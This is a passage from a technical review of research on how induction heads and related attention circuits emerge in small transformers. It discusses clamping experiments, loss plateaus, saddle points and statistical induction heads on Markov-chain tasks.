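| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
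| Attention to the preceding token | Steps 2 to 5 | Similar plateau and drop |
| The whole first-layer computation | Steps 3 to 5 | Much sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| The match operation, including the first layer's part in it | Reading values, copying to the output | Smooth exponential fall |
| The copy operation | The first layer, reading queries and keys, matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
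| The first-layer computation and the copy operation | Reading queries and keys, matching | Closer to an exponential fall |

The "iterations" are probably sequences. The paper's appendix describes a standard run as a million sequences in batches of 32. If so, the drop takes about 6,250 training steps when no part of the circuit is supplied and about 2,340 when the first layer is supplied.

**Attention to the preceding token.** Setting one first-layer head's attention to exactly 1 on the preceding token made surprisingly little difference. Clamping other heads, or several at once, mostly moved the drop slightly earlier or later. The short sequences may be part of the reason. In the equations of Muşat and colleagues, with $N$ pairs, an untrained first layer already gives $1/(2N-1)$ of its attention to the last label's own item. With two pairs this is a third, so perfect attention would only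 triple the initial growth of matching, compared with a 31-fold increase with 16 pairs. The result therefore doesn't show that attention to the preceding token is unimportant in longer contexts.

Clamping all eight first-layer heads in this way severely slowed learning. Later tests in the study suggest that some of these heads normally help with copying, which the clamp prevented.

One experiment supplies the whole first-layer computation by running each sequence through the network twice. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, where letters stand for images and digits for labels, the second layer receives A A 0 B A in the first pass. Each position except the first and last holds the token before it, as if a perfect previous-token head had supplied it. In the second pass, the second layer receives the original sequence but uses the attention pattern recorded in the first pass.

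Besides supplying steps 1 and 2, the clamp keeps the preceding token separate from the current one. In an ordinary transformer, the two share a residual vector and the second layer has to separate them, so the clamp makes the task somewhat easier, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Smeared keys had a similar ambiguity. Supplying only attention to the preceding token changed little, so the larger effect here probably comes from the copying step or from this separation.

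To supply the match operation, the researchers set Head 3's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else. The network then only has to learn to read that label and output it. The loss falls steadily from the start, with no plateau.

Clamping the copy operation means using Head 3's attention scores for the two labels in the sequence directly as the output logits. Because this rules out all other labels, it also gives the network the strategy it would otherwise have learned on its way to 50% accuracy. The loss still plateaus briefly before it drops.

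### From five steps to three subcircuits

Two rules take Singh and colleagues from these curves to a smaller set of parts. If the steps left to learn still produce a plateau and a drop, they must include parts that depend on one another. If the loss falls exponentially, the remaining steps count as one part. By this reasoning the circuit has three subcircuits:

- The first layer attends to the preceding token and copies it forward (steps 1 and 2).
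- The second layer reads queries and keys and matches them (the rest of the match operation).
- The second layer reads the value of the attended label and copies it to the output.

Earlier accounts focused on the first two, on the assumption that copying is easy. But when a clamp supplies copying, only a short plateau remains, which shows that copying also contributes to the delay.

The evidence for treating the first layer as a single part is weaker. No reported clamp leaves only the first layer to learn, so the first layer's curve might have a plateau of its own. Singh and colleagues judge the shapes of the curves by eye, and they say only that the curve for matching is "more exponential". However, their division into three parts holds across five sets of random starting weights.

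The clamping results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the completion hypothesis, in which only the slowest part of the circuit sets the timing. Supplying either the first layer or the copy operation helped, although the two share no steps. The joint growth hypothesis predicts this. It also predicts some benefit from supplying only attention to the preceding token, but that effect was too small to count as support.

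### Why a plateau grows with the number of missing parts

To explain the curves, Singh and colleagues extend the product model to three vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$, which have to reproduce the product of three target vectors:

$$L = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j,k} \left( a_i^* b_j^* c_k^* - a_i b_j c_k \right)^2$$

If $b$ and $c$ are fixed at their targets, gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \lVert b^* \rVert^2 \, \lVert c^* \rVert^2 \, (a^* - a)$$

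The gap between $a$ and its target shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of time, so the loss falls exponentially from the start. With only $c$ fixed, $a$ and $b$ still depend on each other, and the loss plateaus. The plateau is longer when all three are free.

An appendix proves that the point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle point. The usual test looks at the curvature of the loss, but with three vectors all the curvatures at zero vanish, so the test is inconclusive. The proof instead compares two small movements. In the first, one component of each vector moves a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the way to its target. Their product is then $\epsilon^3$ times the target product $P$, and the loss changes by

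$$\Delta L \approx -\epsilon^3 P^2$$

In the second movement, one of the three components moves the opposite way. The product becomes negative, and the loss rises by about the same amount.

The exponent of $\epsilon$ also explains the length of the plateau. With two vectors the loss changes in proportion to $\epsilon^2$, so moving a tenth of the way lowers the loss about ten times as much as it does with three. Each additional part flattens the region around the saddle, which is why the wait grew so steeply with the number of factors in the earlier calculation with single numbers.

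The product model matches the transformer only approximately. The transformer isn't at the zero point during its plateau, because it has already learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence. In the product model, supplying a factor shortens the plateau but hardly changes the length of the drop, whereas supplying the first layer shortened the transformer's drop by more than half. The separation of tokens in that clamp may explain some of the difference, and softmax may explain some of the rest.

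### Smooth alone, abrupt in ordinary training

Singh and colleagues say their three subcircuits evolve smoothly, but the clamped runs show this only for training where the other parts already work. In their three-vector model, $a$ grows smoothly in the clamped run and abruptly in the ordinary one.

The paper's appendix confirms this with two progress measures for $a$, both of which change abruptly. The first is how closely $a$'s direction agrees with the target. The second is what the loss would be at each moment of ordinary training if $b$ and $c$ were made perfect at that moment.

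The transformer behaves in the same way. For each snapshot of an ordinary run, Singh and colleagues made Head 3's attention perfect and measured the loss, which tests how well the network can copy at that point. This loss also drops suddenly, although earlier than the loss with only perfect attention to the preceding token. If copying had developed steadily during the plateau, before matching did, the loss would have declined steadily. Copying therefore develops earlier than the other parts, as Muşat and colleagues derived, but it doesn't seem to develop independently of them.

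Singh and colleagues use this comparison to argue for clamping, because the progress measure doesn't show that copying has no interacting parts. But the progress measure is the better guide to what happened in the ordinary run. Clamping can't show how good each part was at a given time in a network that had to learn them all, only which parts affect one another's learning.

Singh and colleagues tested the dependence more directly by fixing one second-layer head at various induction strengths, rather than supplying a perfect match, and leaving the other heads active. At a strength of 0.4, for example, the head gives 70% of its attention to the correct label and 30% to the incorrect one. As they lowered the strength from 1, the exponential curve became slower. At zero, the usual plateau and drop returned because the fixed head was useless and the network had to learn through the others.

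This is because the initial learning signal for copying is proportional to the strength of the match. Suppose the head adds its attention to each label, multiplied by a copying strength $k$, to that label's logit. If $s$ is the induction strength, the correct label's logit exceeds the incorrect one's by $ks$. The loss for choosing between the two labels is then $\ln(1 + e^{-ks})$, and its gradient at $k = 0$ is $-s/2$. Joint growth requires this kind of dependence, and here the experimenters set the strength of the match themselves.

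The network again learned exponentially when the clamped head attended only to the incorrect label. The formula helps explain this, because a negative $s$ gives $k$ a gradient in the negative direction, so attention to the wrong label can be as informative as attention to the right one. The network copied both labels and then subtracted the incorrect one. This solution transferred less well to new pairs of labels when the clamped attention was slightly imperfect, which may be why networks trained with more than two labels don't find it by themselves.

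### More characters or more labels

Increasing the number of either characters or labels delays the drop. To find out why, Singh and colleagues repeated both changes with two of the three subcircuits clamped, so that the model had only matching or only copying left to learn.

| Change to the data | Learning to match | Learning to copy |
|---|---|---|
| More characters | Slower | About the same |
| More labels | About the same | Much slower |

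With more characters, the network probably has to match more precisely to tell them apart, while more labels require it to send more kinds of token correctly to the output. Adding either characters or labels slowed learning when only the first layer was clamped, so studying the induction head as a whole would have hidden this difference.

This result fits joint growth better than strict completion, because one change slowed matching, the other slowed copying, and both delayed the circuit. Completion could still explain it if a large enough increase in labels made copying the slowest part, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. The result is also less consistent across starting weights than the division into subcircuits. In some ordinary runs, the network learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

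Singh and colleagues suggest that large vocabularies may delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. They didn't test this, and five labels are far fewer than the 50,000 or so tokens of a typical vocabulary.

### Several heads for one job

The finished network is right about 98% of the time when Head 3 is the only second-layer head left on. Accuracy is also about 98% when only Head 3 is switched off, so the weaker heads together can replace it. Switching off any one of those weaker heads has almost no visible effect.

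Olsson and colleagues had recognized this risk in their own removal tests. Singh and colleagues found it more informative to switch off all but one of the second-layer heads. The accuracy of each remaining head corresponded well to its induction strength. The loss also fell each time they switched on another head, so the heads' contributions added up.

The network doesn't need all eight of its second-layer heads to learn. Singh and colleagues trained it eight times from the same starting weights, each time with a different one of these heads active and the rest turned off. Every version reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its loss dropped later than the full network's. Head 3 learned fastest on its own, which may explain why it became the strongest when all eight were active. The other heads didn't follow the same order in both cases. Head 1, for example, emerged second in the full network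 but was the third slowest when trained alone.

One possible explanation is that later heads correct the mistakes of earlier ones, so Head 1 benefits from Head 3's presence. The appendix tests this idea with mixed results. If it were right, the other heads should do especially well on the 1,553 training sequences that Head 3 gets wrong, but they generally do worse on them, perhaps because those sequences are hard. When every head was given perfect attention, the heads did show some division of labour in copying. Head 3 made relatively more mistakes on two of the labels, and Heads 1 and 5 made almost none on them. But Head 3 then got only 58 sequences wrong, which is very little evidence.

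Singh and colleagues also trained networks with Head 3 and one other head. The loss curves came close to the full network's, but the pairs still didn't learn in the order in which the heads had emerged. The researchers leave open why the orders differ.

The first layer has redundant heads too. Heads 1, 2 and 5 attend to the preceding token, and their connections to the second layer overlap:

| Previous-token head in the first layer | Induction heads it can support |
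|---|---|
| Head 1 | Head 3 |
| Head 2 | Heads 1, 2 and 3 |
| Head 5 | Heads 1 and 3 |

The best pair, Head 2 in the first layer with Head 3 in the second, reaches 90% accuracy with the second layer's values held fixed. A previous-token head can thus serve several induction heads, and an induction head can use several previous-token heads. Completing a circuit therefore doesn't depend on one particular head, and "the last part" may be whichever of several similar heads is ready first.

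The other five first-layer heads help with copying. When Singh and colleagues removed them but kept the second layer's attention patterns unchanged, accuracy fell to 34%, whereas removing the three previous-token heads left it at 99.85%. When they kept the values unchanged instead, removing the five heads left accuracy at 99%, while removing the previous-token heads reduced it to 70%. Elhage and colleagues had found little of this value composition in their two-layer language model. In the image task, copying depends on both layers, and the three subcircuits don't correspond neatly to separate groups of weights.

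### Supplying parts in other tasks

The same group used clamping again in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025). They used 12,800 characters, with 20 images of each, so matching now required recognizing different drawings of the same character. With labels reshuffled in every sequence, the network had a long plateau and learned with difficulty. The researchers then froze its second layer and output weights at values from a network trained with fixed labels. The first layer, which could still change, quickly learned its part of the induction circuit.

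By then, the donor network had settled on another strategy. It had memorized which label went with each character, but it could use this only if the correct label was somewhere in the sequence. It had also used induction earlier in training, which might have shaped its second layer. Singh and colleagues therefore trained a new donor on sequences in which the correct label always appeared but never next to a matching character, so an induction head would not have helped. They found that the new donor's second layer could still support induction, but only with weights from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into its training.

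This makes the reorganisation reading more plausible. A second layer can acquire most of what induction needs while learning something else, and the first layer can then adapt to it. The limited window suggests that the second layer may also become too specialised to reuse. Ordinary language models may not build their induction heads this way, since the researchers chose the data and transferred the weights themselves.

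Other studies supply attention patterns for tasks that don't involve induction. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list, modulo 17. During training, they multiplied the attention to the relevant positions by a constant. A factor of 10 from the first step shortened the plateau, and factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened it. The transformer's attention layer has no softmax, so softmax is not necessary for a plateau or for the sudden drop in loss after it.

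Gopalani and Hu also froze different parts at their final weights and retrained the rest. Supplying the attention weights and embeddings removed most of the plateau, but supplying the final MLP layer or only the embeddings and output layer did not. These results fit completion, with attention as the slowest part, but they don't rule out that the MLP layer's slow development normally adds to the plateau. The first-layer experiment of Singh and colleagues shows why it matters that Gopalani and Hu supplied weights. A finished MLP layer needs its input in a particular form, and an attention layer that starts from random weights may not provide it. This mismatch could explain why supplying the MLP layer didn't remove most of the plateau.

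In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by supplying the attention patterns. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented biographies to recall a person's birthplace or employer from the name. They then trained new networks, each using attention patterns taken from a single point in the first network's training. Patterns from after the plateau removed the plateau in the new network. Patterns from early in training were worse than those of an untrained network, probably because they put more attention on words such as "birthplace" than on the person's name. An early solution can therefore hold back a later one, which is consistent with the reorganisation reading, although these networks were recalling stored facts.

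*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) fixes how much attention certain tokens receive, lets the output-value circuit learn, and measures how much a small increase in that attention would then lower the loss. Its results suggest that how fast the query-key circuit learns relative to the output-value circuit determines whether attention keeps sharpening or settles early. The paper describes fixed attention as a diagnostic tool, not a realistic way to train, and the same is true of clamping.

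### How far the results extend to language models

The clamped networks are very small and learn a single task. Singh and colleagues ran everything on a laptop, and each ordinary run took about seven minutes. In their main setting, matching means finding an identical vector among only two candidates, and the loss counts one prediction per sequence. The parts of the circuit may depend on one another less in natural text, where some of them are useful on their own.

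The closest test in language models comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a family of models with published training snapshots, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. For a given prompt, they found the first snapshot in which the model gave the right continuation, then transferred attention patterns from that snapshot to the one before it, without further training. With the patterns of 16 heads, the earlier model recovered most of the missing performance. On a simple repetition task, it needed both a previous-token head and a head that attends to the token to be copied.

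This implies that the earlier model could already read and output the right token if its heads attended to the right place. This fits completion, with attention as the missing part. But the snapshots are mostly 1,000 steps apart and the change falls between two of them, so copying could have improved alongside attention until shortly before the change. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads because their patterns helped most on that prompt, which makes a large recovery more likely.

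In separate experiments on artificial tasks, Baherwani and colleagues added a bias toward the correct attention pattern during training. In the hardest version of one task, models made no progress in 10,000 steps without this bias and learned almost immediately with it. The correct patterns in these tasks depended only on position, however, and the researchers caution that content-dependent patterns, such as those of induction heads, may behave differently.

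*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) studies larger models, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and changes the training signal instead of the activations. It suppresses induction by masking the loss, so that training stops rewarding predictions an induction head could make. This can show what a model learns without much inductive copying, but it doesn't supply a missing part of the circuit.

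Deciding what to supply may be a bigger obstacle to clamping at that scale than the compute required. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clamped training step takes about three times as much compute as a progress measure, and clamped networks often need far fewer steps. In the image task there is always one correct label to attend to, but in ordinary text a word may have occurred many times with different successors, and often none of them comes next. Attention to the preceding token is easy to specify for any text, but that clamp made the least difference in the small network.

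## What the model does during the plateau

The clamping experiments show which missing parts keep the loss flat, but not what the network does during the plateau. It might be changing very little, because all its parts are too weak to improve one another. It might be making progress that barely affects the loss. Or it might have learned a simpler prediction method that must later be replaced.

That last case counts as reorganisation if training dismantles the simpler method by reversing earlier changes, or reuses its heads for a different job. But the network may instead keep what it learned and add to it, in which case no component has to change its role.

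### Counting tokens, then counting pairs

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues studied a task that a network can approach with a simpler, easily recognized method. They generated sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next token depends only on the current one. As in the task of Nichani and colleagues, the network had to estimate each sequence's randomly chosen transition probabilities from the context.

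Take the sequence A B A C A B A B A, from a chain with three tokens. One way to predict the next token is to count how often each token has occurred so far. This is the unigram method. The bigram method counts only what followed earlier occurrences of the current token, A, which were B three times and C once. With $c_{ij}$ for the number of times token $j$ has followed token $i$, $N_i$ for the number of transitions from $i$, and $k$ for the number of different tokens, the bigram estimate is

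$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

The 1 is added because all transition probabilities are equally likely in advance, so a transition that hasn't occurred yet is still possible.

| Next token | Unigram method (simple shares) | Bigram method |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5/9 = 0.56 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| B | 3/9 = 0.33 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| C | 1/9 = 0.11 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

The unigram method favours A, even though A has never followed itself in this sequence, while the bigram method favours B. A network can carry out the bigram method with an induction head that attends to every token that followed an earlier A and averages them. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head.

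In two-layer transformers without MLP layers, trained mostly on chains with two or three tokens, the loss first dropped quickly to the level of the unigram method. It then improved only slightly for a long time, until a second rapid drop brought it close to the best achievable level. The models' predictions also resembled those of the unigram method during the plateau, then shifted toward the bigram predictions around the second drop. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages at different times. One-layer models stayed at the unigram level even after training for eight times as long.

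When the next token depended on the last two tokens, the plateaus followed the same pattern. The model first gave every token equal probability, then counted single tokens, then pairs, then triples.

Any better method would give different predictions from the unigram method, so the move away from unigram predictions doesn't show that training dismantled anything. A head that copies whatever it attends to carries out the unigram method if it attends evenly to the whole context, and the bigram method if it attends only to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Training can therefore change where the head attends without changing the copy operation. An untrained head already attends roughly evenly, so the second layer may have no earlier attention pattern to undo. So far, the model seems to outgrow the unigram method without dismantling it.

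### Whether the simpler method causes a delay

Edelman and colleagues also tested whether the unigram method slows the network down. They trained transformers on two-token chains that ranged between two extremes. At one extreme, the next token hardly depends on the current one, so the unigram method is close to the best possible. At the other, every chain uses the two tokens about equally often in the long run, so counting single tokens is little better than guessing. They tested all the models on the original kind of chain. The models trained on chains where the unigram method was uninformative learned much faster and without a long plateau.

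But this change to the data also makes the bigram method more valuable. The losses below follow from the definitions for very long sequences and are not in the paper. The second row describes chains that use both tokens exactly equally.

| Training data | Even guessing | Unigram method | Bigram method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original random chains | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Chains with an uninformative unigram method | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

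Switching from the unigram to the bigram method lowers the loss by 0.08 nats on the original data and by 0.19 on the altered data. Networks tend to learn stronger patterns faster, as Saxe and colleagues showed for linear networks, so some of the speed-up would probably occur even if the unigram method caused no delay. A cleaner test would vary how useful the unigram method is while holding the bigram method's advantage constant. Edelman and colleagues write that the simpler solution "may delay" the better one, which fits this evidence, though the abstract of a workshop version of *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* omits the "may".

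Their analysis of a minimal model gives a more specific reason to expect a delay. The model gives each earlier position $j$ the score

$$s_j = \sum_{d \ge 0} u_d\, W(x_p, x_{j-d})$$

where $x_p$ is the current token. The weight $u_d$ determines how much the first layer takes from $d$ tokens back, and $W$ determines which pairs of tokens the second layer treats as a match. To predict the next token, the model adds up the scores of all the positions that hold each candidate. If $u_0$ is 1, the other $u_d$ are zero and $W$ is 1 for every pair, all positions count equally, which is the unigram method. The bigram method needs $u_1$ to be 1 instead, and $W$ to be 1 only for identical tokens.

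Edelman and colleagues calculated the first two steps of gradient descent for chains with two tokens. In the first step, the entries of $W$ for identical tokens grow about four times as much as the others, so matching starts to develop immediately. The gradient for the first layer, however, mostly favors $u_0$, which belongs to the unigram method. $u_1$ becomes the largest only in the second step, once $W$ has begun to match. When the chains use both tokens equally, the early gradient no longer strongly favors $u_0$.

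The simpler method can draw the first layer toward the wrong position, and training then has to reverse this, which would be a small amount of dismantling. However, the calculation uses a different loss from the experiments and covers only two steps in a model without softmax. Edelman and colleagues believe a similar mechanism operates in the transformer, "perhaps manifested differently", but they don't demonstrate it.

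One surprising prediction of the minimal model also holds in real transformers. During training, the first layer starts to attend more to tokens an odd number of positions back (one, three, five and so on), although only looking back by one is useful in the end. The reason is easiest to see in chains that use both tokens equally often. Some of these chains tend to repeat the current token and others tend to alternate. Let $\lambda$ be positive for the first kind and negative for the second. The learning signal for looking back $d$ tokens is then proportional to the average of $\lambda^{d+1}$ over all chains. When $d$ is odd, the exponent is even, so every chain contributes a positive amount, whereas for even $d$ the positive and negative contributions cancel.

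The same pattern appeared in the transformer's position weights shortly before the second drop. Therefore, at least toward the end of the plateau, the first layer was already learning which positions to attend to, and some of what it learned was of no use to the finished circuit.

### Why a partial solution can stop training

In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) show that partial solutions like these simpler methods are nearly stationary, meaning the gradient almost vanishes there. This is why the loss plateaus at the levels these methods reach.

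Suppose the next token depends on the last two. After A B, the next token is A with probability 0.9, and after C B it is A with probability 0.1. The two contexts are equally common. A network that looks only at the last token predicts A with probability 0.5 after every B. This is 0.4 too low after A B and 0.4 too high after C B, so the errors average out to zero.

Varre and colleagues write the gradient for any weight $\theta$ as

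$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left\langle p_\theta - p_{\text{true}},\; \frac{\partial \ln p_\theta}{\partial \theta} \right\rangle$$

The gradient for a weight is the average over examples of the error in the predicted probabilities multiplied by how much the prediction would respond to a small change in that weight. At the partial solution, this response is the same after A B as after C B, because the network doesn't distinguish between them. The gradient therefore depends only on the average error, which is zero. Using the token before B would lower the loss, but no small change to a single weight would make the prediction depend on that token.

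Varre and colleagues, for example, analyze a simplified two-layer transformer in which each first-layer head retrieves the token a fixed distance back. In the partial solution, the head that should retrieve the second-to-last token writes nothing, and the second layer doesn't read from it, so changing either part alone has no effect. The same is true of the two-number model when both factors are zero, but unlike that model, the transformer has already learned to predict fairly well by other means.

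Softmax adds to the difficulty because when a position's share of attention is close to zero, the derivative of that share is also close to zero. A head that attends almost only to the positions selected by the simpler rule therefore gets very little signal about the other positions.

The theorem covers partial solutions of any order, but it holds exactly only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely sharp attention. It describes the loss landscape, so it can't show whether training will reach one of these solutions or how long it will stay there. The theorem also covers other partial solutions, such as matching only the second-to-last token, and it alone doesn't explain why a network would learn one rather than another.

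A near-stationary solution also does not have to disappear later. In the same construction, the attention score of an earlier position is a constant $c$ times the number of tokens in its history that match the current position's history. With $c = 2$ and a history of two tokens, the softmax weight before normalization is $e^4 \approx 55$ for a position that matches both tokens, $e^2 \approx 7$ for one match, and 1 for none. Partial matches lose all influence only if $c$ grows without limit.

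Keeping the simpler methods can even be useful. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) includes sequences in which longer contexts with the same ending have related successors, so a match on the ending alone still gives some information about what comes next. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), Zhou and colleagues showed that induction heads can combine partial and full matches in this way instead of counting only exact ones. Where this happens, the network still uses the simpler method as part of the better one.

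### Heads that begin with the same job

Individual heads show the clearest reuse in these experiments. Varre and colleagues trained their simplified transformer on sequences in which each token depends on the two before it. The first layer had two heads, and a complete solution needs one to attend to the preceding token and the other to the token before that.

Both heads first attended evenly to all earlier tokens. At the next plateau, both attended to the preceding token, and the network predicted by the bigram method. Then one head shifted to the token two back, and the loss dropped again. This is reorganisation in the sense used here, because a previous-token head took on a new role. The network kept its old ability because the other head still attended to the preceding token.

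*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) examines this kind of specialisation in more detail, using a task that does not involve induction. Each token depends on several groups of earlier positions, and the rules are the same in every sequence, so the network can store them in its weights. A transformer with one attention layer is enough for this task.

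In the main example, the next token depends on the last 12 tokens in three groups of four. The most recent group has the strongest influence and the most distant the weakest. The network has three heads:

| Training step | Where the heads attend |
|---|---|
| 0 | All three attend evenly |
| 60 | All three attend mainly to the most important group |
| 300 | One attends to the second group, two still to the first |
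| 1,000 | Each attends to a different group |

Yüksel and colleagues call the early phase competitive and the later phase cooperative. They call the early phase competitive because all the heads learn the same dominant pattern, not because one solution suppresses another.

A simplified regression version of the task shows how this sequence can arise. If $h$ heads start out nearly identical, they have nearly identical gradients and change together during training. All of them come to attend to the most important position, and each supplies $1/h$ of the required output. With three heads, each supplies a third, and if one stops attending to that position, the other two have to supply half each.

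The departing head's values change before its attention does. It starts to carry information suited to the next pattern while it still attends mostly to the old position, which adds an unwanted term to the output. The remaining heads learn to subtract this term, and the correction fades as the departing head moves its attention away. Yüksel and colleagues found signs of the same correction in a stripped-down transformer trained on the original task, so that transformer resembles the simplified model in more than the shape of its loss curve.

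A plateau may also occur because the heads have to become different before they can divide the work. In the simplified transformer, smaller random differences in the initial attention weights slowed learning. With no differences at all, the network learned only the first pattern.

Yüksel and colleagues compared the network's predictions with those of transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full network's predictions came close to those of each in turn. This offers some support for their conclusion that the network learned both where to attend and how to use the information at each stage, rather than completing one and then the other.

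The number of visible stages depends on the task. When all three groups were equally important, the network learned one pattern first and the other two at the same time. With too little training data, it completed fewer stages. So several parts can form in the same jump because they are equally useful, even if they don't depend on one another.

An induction circuit also has a match operation, which this task and its one-layer network lack. The findings are most relevant to the previous-token head, which also attends by position. They also help explain the redundant heads that Singh and colleagues found, since several heads may learn the same useful pattern before any of them specializes.

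It is still unclear whether a head's earlier function helps it learn the next one. Attending to the preceding token might make it easier for a head to learn to attend to the token two back, or the head might simply be free to learn something new. One way to test this would be to reset a redundant head to its initial weights during the plateau and see whether the next drop in loss comes earlier or later.

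### Partial answers in other tasks

Small transformers show plateaus on many tasks that have little to do with induction. Gopalani and Hu trained networks with one or two layers on seven simple tasks. The two closest to induction are copying a sequence and rearranging one according to a given permutation, and neither requires the network to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

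In most tasks, the network solved an easier part of the problem during the plateau. The last column of the table is inferred from the tasks, not from measurements of individual weights.

| Task | Output during the plateau | What the finished solution needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adding neighbouring numbers | First answer correct, because it only copies the first input | The same first answer |
| Running totals | First answer correct | The same first answer |
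| Adding numbers of up to four digits | Leading digit of the sum correct (0 or 1) | The same leading digit |
| Rearranging a sequence | Right tokens in the wrong order | The same tokens, with attention to the right positions |
| Counting how often each number occurs | Almost entirely repeated outputs | Different outputs |
| Copying or reversing a sequence | Repeated outputs, during a very short plateau | Different outputs |

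The first three partial solutions remain correct, so the network seems to build on them, although different weights might produce the same answers later. The rearrangement task is the closest match to the Omniglot task's plateau at 50% accuracy. In both tasks, the network can already restrict its output to suitable tokens but still has to learn which one to select.

In the task of adding neighbouring numbers, the network began repeating the same answer. Within about 50 training steps, around 80% of its answers were the same as the next one, compared with about 6% of the correct answers.

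During the plateau, the hidden states, the vectors inside the network at each position, became nearly parallel. Gopalani and Hu measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity rose to about 0.95, excluding the first answer, which the network already gets right. The similarity was not high at the start of training, and it arose in the hidden states after the attention layer, not in those before it.

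The network doesn't simply pick up repetition from its training data. In the running-totals task, where two consecutive answers are never the same, the network didn't learn to repeat an answer immediately, but it still used only a few different answers in each sequence. When the task was to repeat the first input throughout, the loss had no noticeable plateau, so repetition seems easy for a transformer to learn. Gopalani and Hu leave open why training produces repetition when it isn't the right answer.

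Meanwhile, attention was already improving. Gopalani and Hu tracked the share of attention that went to the positions the finished network uses. On the task of adding neighbouring numbers, this share rose gradually from near zero to about 0.8. Much of the increase came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. Repetition and similarity began to decline during the same period.

This is hidden progress, but it doesn't favor completion over joint growth, since the factors in the product model also grow during the plateau.

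The interventions show that the repetitive state depends on attention. With the tenfold boost to attention described earlier, the similarity peaked at about 0.6 instead of 0.95, and only briefly. Starting the same intervention in the middle of the plateau made the similarity fall immediately. Reducing attention to the right positions kept the network in the repetitive state longer. Because these experiments change attention and not the hidden states directly, they don't establish whether near-parallel states prolong the plateau or are only a symptom of undeveloped attention.

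Gopalani and Hu found the same symptoms in language models. They gave 100 science questions to early training snapshots of Pythia and had each snapshot generate eight tokens per question. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many answers just repeated one token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, another model with published snapshots, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and fell to 0.43 by step 600.

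The repetitive state isn't limited to small networks or artificial tasks. But Gopalani and Hu did not look for induction heads in these snapshots, and a language model may leave this state well before its induction circuit forms. Hoogland and colleagues' small language model learned word pairs and common sequences before it formed induction heads, and a model that can only repeat a line break hasn't learned those yet. Training undoes the near-parallel states, but this is weak evidence of reorganisation because those states have no known useful function that the induction circuit could take over or displace.

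### A jump with no rival to displace

A plateau and a sudden drop can also occur with hardly any competing solution. Edelman and colleagues' minimal model can represent the unigram method, but its predictions stayed close to that method for much less time than the transformer's did, if they came close at all. It still had a long plateau before the final drop, while the first layer learned to look back one token. The three-number model of Muşat and colleagues also lacks a strong competing solution, because its only early solution uses an output weight that the finished circuit still needs.

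Finding a simple rule that describes a network's predictions during the plateau doesn't show that the rule holds the network back. This is a serious objection to explaining the plateau by displacement, because a network that has stopped improving still makes predictions, and a simple rule can often describe them. At the stationary points that Varre and colleagues describe, for example, the gradient vanishes because the network is insensitive to the missing information, not because the simpler method interferes with the better one.

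A partial solution can even help the induction head form, as guessing among the labels in the context did in Reddy's small model. The unigram method, which counts single tokens, seems to have had the opposite effect in the Markov task. The effects may differ because guessing among the labels trains the classifier, which the induction head needs in order to be useful, whereas the unigram method in the minimal Markov model pulls the first layer toward the current token when the circuit needs the preceding one.

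The simpler method that ordinary language models learn first is different from the one in the Markov task. According to earlier work summarised in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), induction heads emerge after bigram learning. The model mostly stores these bigrams in its weights rather than counting them in the current context. They remain useful after the induction circuit forms, because most texts contain many words that haven't appeared earlier in the text, so there is little pressure in training to remove them. Training can still reassign some of the heads that contributed to this bigram knowledge, as Wang and colleagues observed in their two-layer language model.

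## What in the training data sets the timing

A model that can rely on stored associations gains less from looking back at its input, so the training data should affect whether an induction circuit forms, and how soon. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) gave early evidence of this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers on sequences of eight Omniglot characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth character for the network to label. In most of their experiments, a character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorize the labels or copy one from the context.

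Two tests told these strategies apart. In the first, the characters were new and got random labels in every sequence, so only the context helped. In the second, the ninth character was familiar but missing from the context, so only memory helped. Chan and colleagues then gave the training data properties that natural language has:

| Property | Example from language | What changed in the experiment |
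|---|---|---|
| Burstiness (items appear in clusters) | A surname that is rare in English but occurs on every page of one novel | The share of sequences that already showed the ninth character's class three times |
| Many rare classes | Thousands of surnames, each of them uncommon | The number of classes, from 100 to 12,800 |
| Changing meanings | "Bank", which usually keeps one meaning within a text but not across texts | The number of possible labels per class, with one label used throughout a sequence |
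| Skewed frequencies | A few words like "the" that make up much of any text, while most words are rare | How much more common some classes were than others |

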